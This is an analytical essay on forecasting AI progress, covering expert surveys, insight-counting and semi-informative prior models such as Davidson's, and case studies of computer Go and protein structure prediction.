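The survey also asked for dates directly. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence within 40 years, or by 2056, the same as the median date implied by the fractions. This agreement may be luck rather than strong support for both methods. Asking for the date in other ways gave less consistent answers, as Hanson would have predicted, and restricting the fractions to experienced researchers moves the implied date to 2162.

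Dates given directly can also change quickly. The median in the 2022 survey was 2059, according to Epoch AI. A year later AI Impacts asked a larger group of researchers nearly identical questions, and PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports a date 12 years earlier, 2047. An answer about the past 20 years can't change that fast, because 19 of those years are the same as last time. This makes Hanson's method less sensitive to excitement over a good year, but also slow to reflect a real change.

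### Where is human level?

The specialists seem to disagree about what counts as human level. Faltings and Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions, had reached or passed human level 20 years earlier. Rossi, who works on constraint reasoning, said her field had come 10 per cent of the way and was slowing down. Perhaps Faltings and Kautz were thinking of solving a timetable once someone has written down the rules, while Rossi was thinking of everything a person does when drawing one up. In robotics, Legault's answer implies another 380 years, and Dollar's implies more than 1,980 for grasping alone.

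Hanson sets a demanding end point. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he doubts that researchers could yet solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve. AI researchers might reply that they can reproduce an insect's core abilities, but he thinks an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. By that standard, a system that does very well on a test may have covered very little of the distance. This is a fair point about general ability, but it makes estimates of progress hard to check, since nobody can say what 10 per cent of the way would look like. Measured scales such as METR's time horizon avoid this problem by fixing the tasks in advance.

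Hanson also chose his respondents informally. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, objected that "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" is not an objective criterion for a survey. Hanson himself had called for a survey of senior experts in other areas. The 2016 survey was more systematic, but it covered only machine learning researchers, so it left out subfields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, where Hanson's respondents saw a long way to go.

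### When subfields move together

Estimating a date for human-level AI from answers about subfields requires an assumption about how many subfields must reach human level first. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield does. If every subfield must reach human level, the date depends on the slowest, which in Hanson's survey is thousands of years away. If a few are enough, human-level AI could arrive within decades.

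Subfields also borrow from one another, so a single method that works for language, vision and robotics would speed up all three, and separate extrapolations would miss this. Hanson's list hints at such an effect. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) records only one respondent who had seen acceleration, but in 2015 and 2016 Kelley, Kautz and Legault each reported acceleration in a different subfield within the last few years. A shared method would produce this pattern, though three people are very little evidence.

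In the 2016 survey, respondents who gave their area as machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a median wait of 32 years, while those who named a narrow subfield implied 44. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level only when all its parts do, the wait for the whole field should be the longer one. The first group may have been thinking of one general method that makes many of the specialised ones unnecessary.

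Hanson replies that progress is not especially lumpy and that the current boom looks much like earlier ones. He argues that if breakthroughs are small and nobody knows how much work remains, there is no good reason to think the field is five years from the end rather than halfway. The argument works as a starting assumption, but it has become weaker since he made it because measured progress has sped up.

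### Counting insights

The Median Group, a research organisation, counted past discoveries instead of relying on the specialists' judgement. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the group's definition of an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that improves what a system can do without using more resources. The definition is meant to exclude gains that come only from bigger computers.

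According to Epoch AI, the group listed discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. The user then guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model extends the line to estimate when they will find the rest.

On a straight line, the number of insights cancels out:

years left = years so far × (1 − share found) ÷ share found

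If progress from 1945 to 2025 covered 90 per cent of the distance to a milestone, about 9 years remain at the same average pace. If it covered 50 per cent, 80 years remain, and if it covered 10 per cent, 720 years remain. The estimate depends on the share already covered, which can't be worked out from the history of progress, although the history does show how steady the pace has been.

Users who don't want to pick one share can use a Pareto distribution, which gives some probability to very large totals. In its usual form, the chance that AI needs more than k times as many insights as researchers have found is k<sup>−α</sup>. The group's model gives AI a 4 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. An α of about 0.23 roughly reproduces these figures. It implies an 85 per cent chance that researchers have found less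 than half of the insights they need and an even chance that they need more than 20 times as many as they have, neither of which a count of past discoveries could establish.

The assumption of linear progress is also doubtful. Epoch AI notes that it is too optimistic if researchers have found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. When its staff weighted five models of AI timelines, they gave this one a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.50 for a model based on the computing that brains and evolution use. That seems about right. It is also hard to define an insight in a way that can be counted. The transformer is clearly an insight, but Gundlach and colleagues found that most of its advantage over the LSTM appears only with large amounts of computing, so there is no obvious way to score it when counting ideas separately from resources.

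### How expert forecasts have turned out

Enough time has passed to check some expert forecasts, though only for milestones well short of human level. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compares the 2016 survey's median dates for many specific tasks with what happened, and finds that the experts had expected six milestones too early and six too late, usually by a small margin. The median dates for folding laundry and playing Angry Birds at the required level had passed, but AI still couldn't do either.

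Forecasts made in 2022 did worse. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the relevant subjects and others *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

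| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters weren't simply pessimistic about technology, so it would be wrong to correct all their forecasts in the same direction.

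One result from the tournament supports Hanson's preference for extrapolation. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule. However, many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules. The rule also continued trends in measured quantities, whereas Hanson extrapolates from a judgement about distance.

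In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

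This miss is less dramatic than it sounds. As a reader of the article pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent. Several earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. But the 2022 forecasts missed in the same direction, so the institute's conclusion doesn't rest on one test. The experts may be catching up. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

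People who expect fast progress have made the opposite mistake of overestimating it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how 413 people did at forecasting AI in 2025. Three who work for the project, which is known for short timelines, came 10th, 16th and 41st. Each did worst on a question where he had overestimated progress. For one, this was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, and for the other two it was RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, progress was faster than the forecasters as a group had expected.

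The AI Futures Project doesn't base its forecasts on expert surveys because, according to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), experts are nowhere near a consensus and most don't seem to have thought much about general AI. But explicit models can be unstable too. Between April and December 2025, the project's median date for the full automation of coding moved by three to five years, and changes to the model accounted for more of the shift in its views than new evidence about AI did.

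## Estimating difficulty when no partial progress is visible

People can answer Hanson's question about how far a field has come only if they can see its progress. Nobody has proved the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and a mathematician who has spent ten years on it can't report that it is 30 per cent proved. For milestones like this, a forecaster may know only how much effort people have put in without success.

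In a series of essays on the website of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt works out how to estimate a problem's difficulty when no partial progress is visible. He treats difficulty as the total effort needed to solve the problem, and assumes that the problem stays completely unsolved until that point. Real research also involves luck, and some researchers are better than others, but he doubts that allowing for these factors would change the estimates much.

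### Log-uniform difficulty

He is interested in problems whose difficulty people can't place even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, no tenfold range of difficulty should get more than 30 per cent of a forecaster's belief. On a logarithmic scale, that belief then forms a broad, smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt approximates the hump with a flat box, which makes the difficulty *log-uniform*: every factor of ten between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y* is equally likely. This gives

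chance of success by total effort z = log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

Doubling total effort from z to 2z adds log 2 to the numerator for any z, so each doubling adds the same amount to the chance of success. For example, going from 10 to 20 researcher-years raises the chance by as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Suppose a field has spent 100 researcher-years on a problem without solving it, and the total effort required is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the total effort to 200 researcher-years would then solve the problem with probability log<sub>10</sub>(2) ÷ 3, or about 10 per cent.

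### Laplace's rule

A much older rule gives a very different answer. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and began by considering every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, his rule gives the next trial a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *m* trials gives

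chance of at least one success = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

If each researcher-year is a trial, then after 100 failures the next 100 succeed with probability 100 ÷ 201, or about 50 per cent. The two rules compare as follows:

| Chance of success, after 100 researcher-years of failure | Log-uniform over three factors of ten | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| In the next researcher-year | 0.14% | 0.98% |
| By a total of 200 | 10% | 50% |
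| By 1,000 | 33% | 90% |
| By 10,000 | 67% | 99% |
| By 100,000 | 100% | 99.9% |

The difference comes from how each rule divides probability among the three factors of ten still ahead. The log-uniform rule gives a third to each. Laplace's rule gives 90 per cent to the first, 9 per cent to the second and 0.9 per cent to the third, so it nearly always makes the problem look close to solved.

Treating every success rate as equally likely sounds like an admission of ignorance, but it's actually a strong opinion. A problem that typically takes 1,000 researcher-years has a success rate of about one in 1,000 per researcher-year, and Laplace's starting point gives only a tenth of a per cent of belief to rates that low. It badly fails Cotton-Barratt's test for deep uncertainty. (The three-factor box just fails it too, with 33 per cent in each factor of ten, though he says the 30 per cent can be adjusted.)

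### Choosing the upper limit

The 10 per cent estimate depends on a guess about the upper limit of the difficulty. If the difficulty could lie anywhere in the next six factors of ten, the next doubling has a 5 per cent chance of success. If it must lie within the next factor of ten, the chance is 30 per cent. Errors in this guess matter fairly little, since raising the upper limit a thousandfold only halves the estimate.

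The upper limit also means that each failure raises the chance that the next doubling will succeed, because the same total probability is spread over fewer remaining doublings. If the first doubling fails, the second has an 11 per cent chance of success, and if that fails too, the third has a 13 per cent chance. After nine failed doublings, the tenth is certain to succeed, which is odd because few people would become certain of success after that much failure.

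The Pareto distribution, which the Median Group used for insights, avoids this because it has no upper limit. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is 1 − 2<sup>−α</sup>, no matter how many earlier ones have failed. An α of 1 gives 50 per cent, like Laplace's rule. The α of 0.23 that roughly reproduced the Median Group's forecast gives 15 per cent, and an α of 0.15 gives about 10 per cent. Cotton-Barratt prefers the box because people find it easier to guess an upper limit than an α.

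Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. If a forecaster gives that an 80 per cent chance, the next doubling in the example succeeds with probability 8 per cent instead of 10. Failure then also counts as evidence that the problem is impossible. If total effort rises tenfold without success, the chance that a solution exists falls from 80 per cent to 73. (Failure can also mean that people are using a poor approach.)

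Cotton-Barratt lists cases where a flat distribution over difficulty is inappropriate. A project may include a long, predictable stretch of work and be unable to finish before that work is done. There may be a slow method that is sure to work, in which case a lot of the probability should be placed at that method's cost. People can also sometimes see that they aren't close. For example, although we don't know how hard fusion is, nobody thinks that spending another $100 today will produce a working fusion power station.

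### From doublings to dates

A team of five that has spent 100 researcher-years over 20 years needs another 20 years to double its total. If total effort is growing by 20 per cent a year, doubling it takes 3.8 years. In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt shows that if each doubling of effort has an equal chance of success, exponential growth in funding gives each year an equal chance too. At 20 per cent growth, total effort takes 38 years to increase a thousandfold, so each year covers 2.6 per cent of the original range on a logarithmic scale.

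He tries the method on fusion, guessing an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. That gives a 7.5 per cent chance of success within the next doubling of total spending. He offers the figures only as an illustration and wants better-researched ones before anyone relies on the result.

Some evidence suggests that difficulties are spread out in this way. If a field contains many unrelated problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, each doubling of total effort should solve about the same number of them. A third essay by Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady pace while the resources behind them grew exponentially. The number of approved drugs in the United States has followed the same pattern, though possibly for other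 reasons. Roland Wagner-Döbler found logarithmic returns in mature fields, but in new fields output grew with the square root of the input. He counted first-rate contributors to a field, and it is unclear how well that measures progress.

This is decent support for the log-uniform rule as a description of fields. It is less help with a single problem, because it doesn't determine where the distribution's range should end.

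### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The best-known attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to AI is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that AGI has not arrived. He then asks what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

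If each year of research counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance (16 ÷ 81) of AGI in the next 16 years. Davidson rejects this because the same rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and 91 per cent in the first ten. The rule's estimates also depend on the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99 per cent.

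His solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If this *first-trial probability* is 1/N, then after *n* failures

chance of success in the next m trials = m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability is 1/300, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 equal to 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 per cent. Without the 64 years of failure, the chance over a 16-year period would have been 5.1 per cent. Someone who already expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. A very low forecast from this method is therefore mainly due to the first-trial probability.

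(The formula also contains an assumption about how fast failure should change the forecaster's mind. Davidson calls this setting the number of *virtual successes* and usually sets it to 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, 100 failures then halve the yearly chance, to 1/200. Setting it to 0.1 would cut the chance to 1/1100, which he thinks is far too large a reaction.)

To choose the first-trial probability, he looks at four kinds of event that AGI might resemble:

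| Comparison | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 as a cautious estimate, 1/50 as an optimistic one |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He finds the first comparison the most informative and the last the least, but describes all the arguments as fairly weak. His preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100 gives a 1.5 to 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

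### Start dates and kinds of trial

The start date determines how many failures count. Davidson also considers starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable. If earlier attempts had no real hope of success, their failure is only weak evidence of difficulty. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the later start raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 12 to 19 per cent, but with 1/300 it rises only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent.

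Moving the start date to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, cuts the forecast to 0.2 per cent. This counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the 1990s. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress makes the whole period before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, which raises the forecast back to about 3 per cent.

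The choice of trial matters more, because a calendar year counts the same whether ten people are working on AI or 100,000. As an alternative, Davidson counts each one per cent increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. He starts from a version of the Jones equation in which every such increase improves the technology by the same percentage. He then assumes that each one per cent improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's idea that equal proportional increases in effort should be given equal chances of success.

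The first-trial probability of 1/300 per year came from looking at typical research fields, so Davidson needed a typical growth rate to convert it. He used 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research, and took 11 per cent for AI, based on the growth in published papers. At that rate, each year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a typical year. The 64 years of failure become 159, the 16 years ahead become 40, and the formula gives

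40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

Faster growth increases both the failures and the trials to come, but the large constant in the denominator stays the same, so the forecast rises.

His third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. By his figures, that amount grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He expected it to grow by another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, or 6.3 if it cost $100 billion.

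One way to forecast AGI is to assume a log-uniform distribution, which gives every factor of ten in computing the same probability within a chosen range. Davidson starts the range at the computing needed to run a human brain for two weeks, about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and ends it at an estimate of all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution, 10<sup>41</sup>. He reserves 20 per cent for AGI needing more than that, which leaves 4 per cent for each factor of ten. After allowing for the part of the range that developers had already covered, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 15 per cent with the smaller of two computing budgets and 29 per cent with the larger. Three other methods give lower figures, and his average for compute-based forecasts is 15 per cent.

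The full set of estimates for 2036 is:

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| One per cent more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| One per cent more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(The central and high figures for compute already give half their weight to a late start.)

Davidson combined the three kinds of trial with equal weights, assigned a 10 per cent weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted all the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far. In 2021 this gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 were 1 and 18 per cent.

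Those figures date from 2021, and some of the inputs have changed a great deal since. Training compute has been growing at least fourfold a year, which amounts to 3.3 orders of magnitude in five and a half years. At that rate, the increase that Davidson's cautious case spread over 16 years would have been complete by about 2026. But more years have also passed without AGI, and Davidson calculated that his 8 per cent estimate would drop to 4.6 per cent if it had not arrived by 2025.

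### Objections and replies

Building AGI probably takes several advances, some of which depend on others, so success was much less likely in 1957 than in 1990. Davidson agrees that this is an objection to assuming the same chance of success every year, and tested a version in which several independent goals all have to be met. He kept the chance of success within the first 100 years fixed, so that only the timing changed. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two goals and 6.9 per cent with a hundred, because adding goals makes success less likely in the early years and more likely later.

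This reply works only for someone who has no idea how many goals remain. A forecaster who knows what is missing should use that knowledge. In a separate calculation, Davidson supposed that three independent goals were still unmet in 2020 and applied Laplace's rule to each. The chance of meeting all three by 2036 is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objects that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. The lack of a clear first trial isn't very damaging, because Davidson can choose the probability by considering a longer period, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25 per cent chance of success in the first century. The objection about the probability is harder to answer, because someone still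 has to justify the 25 per cent, and his comparisons are consistent with anything from about 3 per cent to well over half.

If the method works for AGI, it should also work for other ambitious technologies. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gives the examples of mind reading and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Using a generous first-trial probability for enough of these technologies would lead us to expect a constant stream of world-changing inventions. Davidson anticipated this problem, which is why he caps the probability at about 1/100. For more far-fetched goals, such as finding the philosopher's stone, he would use a much lower first-trial probability, an earlier start date and a higher chance that the goal is impossible.

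He also concedes that the method is not sensitive enough to how a milestone is defined. A slightly easier or harder definition of AGI would probably not change anyone's judgement about which technologies it resembles, so the forecast would stay the same.

The method's most serious limitation, which Davidson chose deliberately, is that the person in isolation never hears what AI systems can do. He warns that this makes the forecast for the next few years too high whenever current systems are plainly far from AGI. It could also make the forecast too low when systems are improving quickly. Davidson meant his 8 per cent as a starting point for forecasters to adjust with evidence about actual progress. There is now a lot of that evidence for general AI, so the method is more useful for milestones where every attempt has failed.

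### Open mathematics problems as a test

Mathematics has many such milestones. A conjecture usually has a date when someone proposed it, and a proof either exists or doesn't. Davidson's figure of 1/170 comes from AI Impacts, which studied how long notable conjectures stay open and estimated the chance that mathematicians resolve one in the next year. If that chance stayed constant, mathematicians would resolve half of these conjectures within about 118 years.

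An average like this can't show which rule is right, because the rules differ mainly in how they treat a problem's age. The table gives the chance that a conjecture is resolved in a further period as long as the one it has already been open, assuming steady effort:

| Years open so far | Constant chance of 1/170 | Davidson's formula, starting at 1/170 | Log-uniform over three factors of ten | Laplace's rule |
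|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 5% | 10% | 48% |
| 100 | 45% | 27% | 10% | 50% |
| 300 | 83% | 39% | 10% | 50% |

For young problems, Laplace's rule gives a different estimate from the other rules. For very old problems, assuming a constant chance of solution looks far too optimistic unless a problem's age makes no difference to that chance. A dated list of conjectures, including those still open, would help show which rule fits best.

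A conjecture that has been open longer probably has a lower chance of being resolved each year, because the easy problems tend to be resolved first. Imagine 100 conjectures, half with a yearly chance of 1/20 and half with 1/500. The average chance starts at 2.6 per cent. After 50 years, mathematicians have resolved nearly all the easy ones and few of the hard ones, so the average for those left is 0.6 per cent, although no individual problem has become harder. A list of notable conjectures may also contain too many hard problems, because a conjecture can become notable by resisting proof. This would make the typical problem look harder than it is, even though AI Impacts did not explicitly select its conjectures for difficulty.

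The number of years a problem has been open is also a poor measure of the effort spent on it. Suppose that over the past 50 years one famous conjecture has had 200 researcher-years of work, while 100 obscure ones have each had half a researcher-year. Each problem then gets one more researcher-year. Total effort on the famous conjecture rises by half a per cent, and under the three-factor log-uniform rule its chance of being solved is less than one in a thousand. Effort on each obscure problem triples, which gives each a 16 per cent chance, so the expected number solved is about 16.

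An AI system that can, with little effort, give every problem on a long list its first serious attempt could solve 16 problems in quick succession that had each been open for half a century. This would be a real achievement, but most of it would reflect how little anyone had tried before. A forecaster who looked only at the dates might conclude that the famous problem was next.

Mathematicians rarely publish their failures, so it is often hard to tell whether an unsolved problem is difficult or just neglected. Partial results by several people are a good sign that a problem has had serious attention. A short solution using standard methods suggests that the problem had been neglected, though some short proofs are very hard to find.

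The same check is useful for AI milestones. A robotics task may have gone unsolved for 20 years with only a couple of doctoral students working on it occasionally, for a total of perhaps eight researcher-years. A company that assigns 20 engineers to the task will double that total in five months.

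## Checking whether a change of method has broken the trend

A trend is useful only while a field keeps using roughly the methods that produced it. Computer Go is a good example of what happens when the method changes, because there is a long record of how strong the programs were and several people published forecasts in advance.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu (a beginner) down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 7 dan, with professional ranks above that. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts.

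The first Go program dates from 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020, AI Impacts) estimates that programs passed beginner level by 1987 and the best human players in 2017, so crossing the human range took more than 30 years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. The two findings are consistent, because the human range is about 38 stones if a top professional counts as a 9-dan amateur.

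Progress was less steady over short periods. At the Ing Cup, where the winning program played strong teenagers, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but over another three years it didn't fall at all.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Early Go programs relied on rules that people wrote by hand, such as bonuses for surrounding a point or splitting an enemy group. Programmers could not simply copy the method that had worked in chess, which looks many moves ahead and scores the resulting positions. A chess player has about 40 possible moves each turn, while a Go player can have more than 250 (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014, *Go-bot, Go*). Go positions are also much harder to score. Faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006 because the programs had no good way to use them (computer-go.info, *A graphical representation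 of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*).

In 2006 programmers began to use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which replaces the scoring with random play. The program repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow a promising line through the moves examined so far.
2. From the end of that line, play random legal moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. Record the win or loss for every position along the line.
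4. Add one new position to the tree of examined moves.

After thousands of random games, move A might have led to a win 73 per cent of the time and move B 54 per cent. The program usually picks the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is better evidence than 7 in 10. It needs little more than the rules, and a faster computer lets it play more games.

The effect was large. The Go program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on KGS, a server where people and programs play each other, according to a blog post that Leitl (2012) reposted in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*. In 1997 the researcher John Tromp bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet 4–0 in 2010, but lost a rematch to Zen 3–1 in January 2012.

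By early 2009, the best commercial programs were six or seven stones stronger than GNU Go, which was still about as good as any program that didn't use Monte Carlo methods. Monte Carlo methods had produced six or seven years' worth of ordinary progress in about three years, though better hardware helped.

Grace's three-decade record includes this shift, so the trend of one stone a year spans more than one method. Anyone who extends the trend is already assuming that new methods will keep turning up.

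### Forecasts of the same event

In August 2008 a Monte Carlo Go program called MoGo beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap, and Kim thought eight stones would be hard for him. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn estimated how long faster hardware would take to close the gap. Doubling MoGo's computing power gave it a 63 per cent win rate against the original version, which is worth about half a stone. Gaining one stone would therefore take four times the computing power, or about four years of Moore's law, and gaining eight would take 32 years. Hearn noted that this estimate didn't include improvements in the method, but guessed that these might save only a decade or so.

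The table compares his estimate with some others. They concern slightly different milestones, from beating one professional to beating everyone.

| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | Judgement | About 2017 |
| Hearn | 2008 | Hardware alone | 2040 |
| One stone a year, from MoGo's eight | 2008 | Long-run trend | 2016 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Trend in program strength | 2015 |
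| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Judgement | 2020 at the latest |

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017.

Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time. When *Wired* asked him when a machine would win without a handicap, he said "I think maybe ten years", but added that he didn't like making predictions (*The Mystery of Go*, 2014). His guess was reasonable given what he had just seen. Crazy Stone needed a four-stone handicap against a top professional, and it had taken from January 2012 to March 2014 to rise from 5 dan to 6 dan. At that pace, gaining another four stones would have taken almost nine years. Schaeffer and his co-authors also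 noticed that progress had slowed.

Yamashita extrapolated from a period of faster progress. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015, so his forecast was accurate partly because of when he made it.

Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, predicted roughly when a program would beat the best Go players, but he was wrong about the method. He expected chess-style search to succeed and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much, but AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. One correct date is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understood what was driving progress.

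### How much of AlphaGo's jump came from its method

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo's first victory as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Brundage replied that nobody had surveyed experts properly and that several people had expected it sooner. He also argued that much of the surprise came from comparing a big project with small ones.

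AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the earlier programs. DeepMind trained it on a large collection of human games from KGS, which may also have contributed. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, the chips that run neural networks. Crazy Stone used slightly fewer than 48 processors and no GPUs. (These are the machines that chose the moves during play. Training took other computing, and computer-go.info gives 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs for the match against Fan Hui.)

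DeepMind's tests allow a rough comparison between AlphaGo and other Go programs at equal computing power. With 48 processors and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no stronger than the newest version of Zen. Its Elo rating rose from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 as DeepMind added hardware. Going from one GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, so each doubling added roughly 100 points. Grace had found about the same gain per doubling in earlier Monte Carlo programs.

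Nobody seems to have tried the opposite experiment, running Crazy Stone on AlphaGo's computers. Under Hearn's rule of half a stone per doubling, 40 times as many processors would have given it about 2.7 of the four stones it needed. The real gain would probably have been smaller. Grace reports that each extra doubling adds less, and that programs gain less from a cluster of separate machines than from one large machine.

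The first reason to think the method mattered is that AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network, which Silver and colleagues presented as a new approach. A *policy network* suggests good moves, so that the search wastes less time on bad ones. A *value network* estimates who is winning in a given position. According to *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), AlphaGo's policy network played better than about 95 per cent of human players without searching ahead. Earlier Monte Carlo programs, which did search ahead, had beaten about 90 per cent.

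Small teams benefited from neural networks too. One or two people at Facebook wrote darkforest, which gained two or three dan in a few months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen that used neural networks briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Those gains can't be due to a team of 20, although the largest version of darkforest used 64 GPUs.

Later programs strengthened the case. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu (2019) trained KataGo from scratch, without human games, to the level of a strong professional or slightly better. Training took a week on several dozen GPUs. Once people knew what to build, they did not need a massive cluster or a large team.

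Brundage was right that effort, data and hardware explain a good part of the jump in Go performance, and the new method explains why it suddenly made sense to spend so much on Go. The deviation from the long-run trend was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Crazy Stone needed a four-stone handicap, and at one stone a year, programs would have closed that gap in 2018, two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Measured against the slower pace of 2012–2014, AlphaGo's win came about seven years early.

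### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists have long wanted to predict the shape from the sequence, and since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, which uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The organisers treat about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

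In the hardest category, where no similar protein is available to copy from, progress was slow for a long time:

| Contest | Groups | Best group's median score, hardest category |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2016 | 100 or more in most years | About 40 or below |
| 2018 | 98 | 58.9 (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | About 100 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) |

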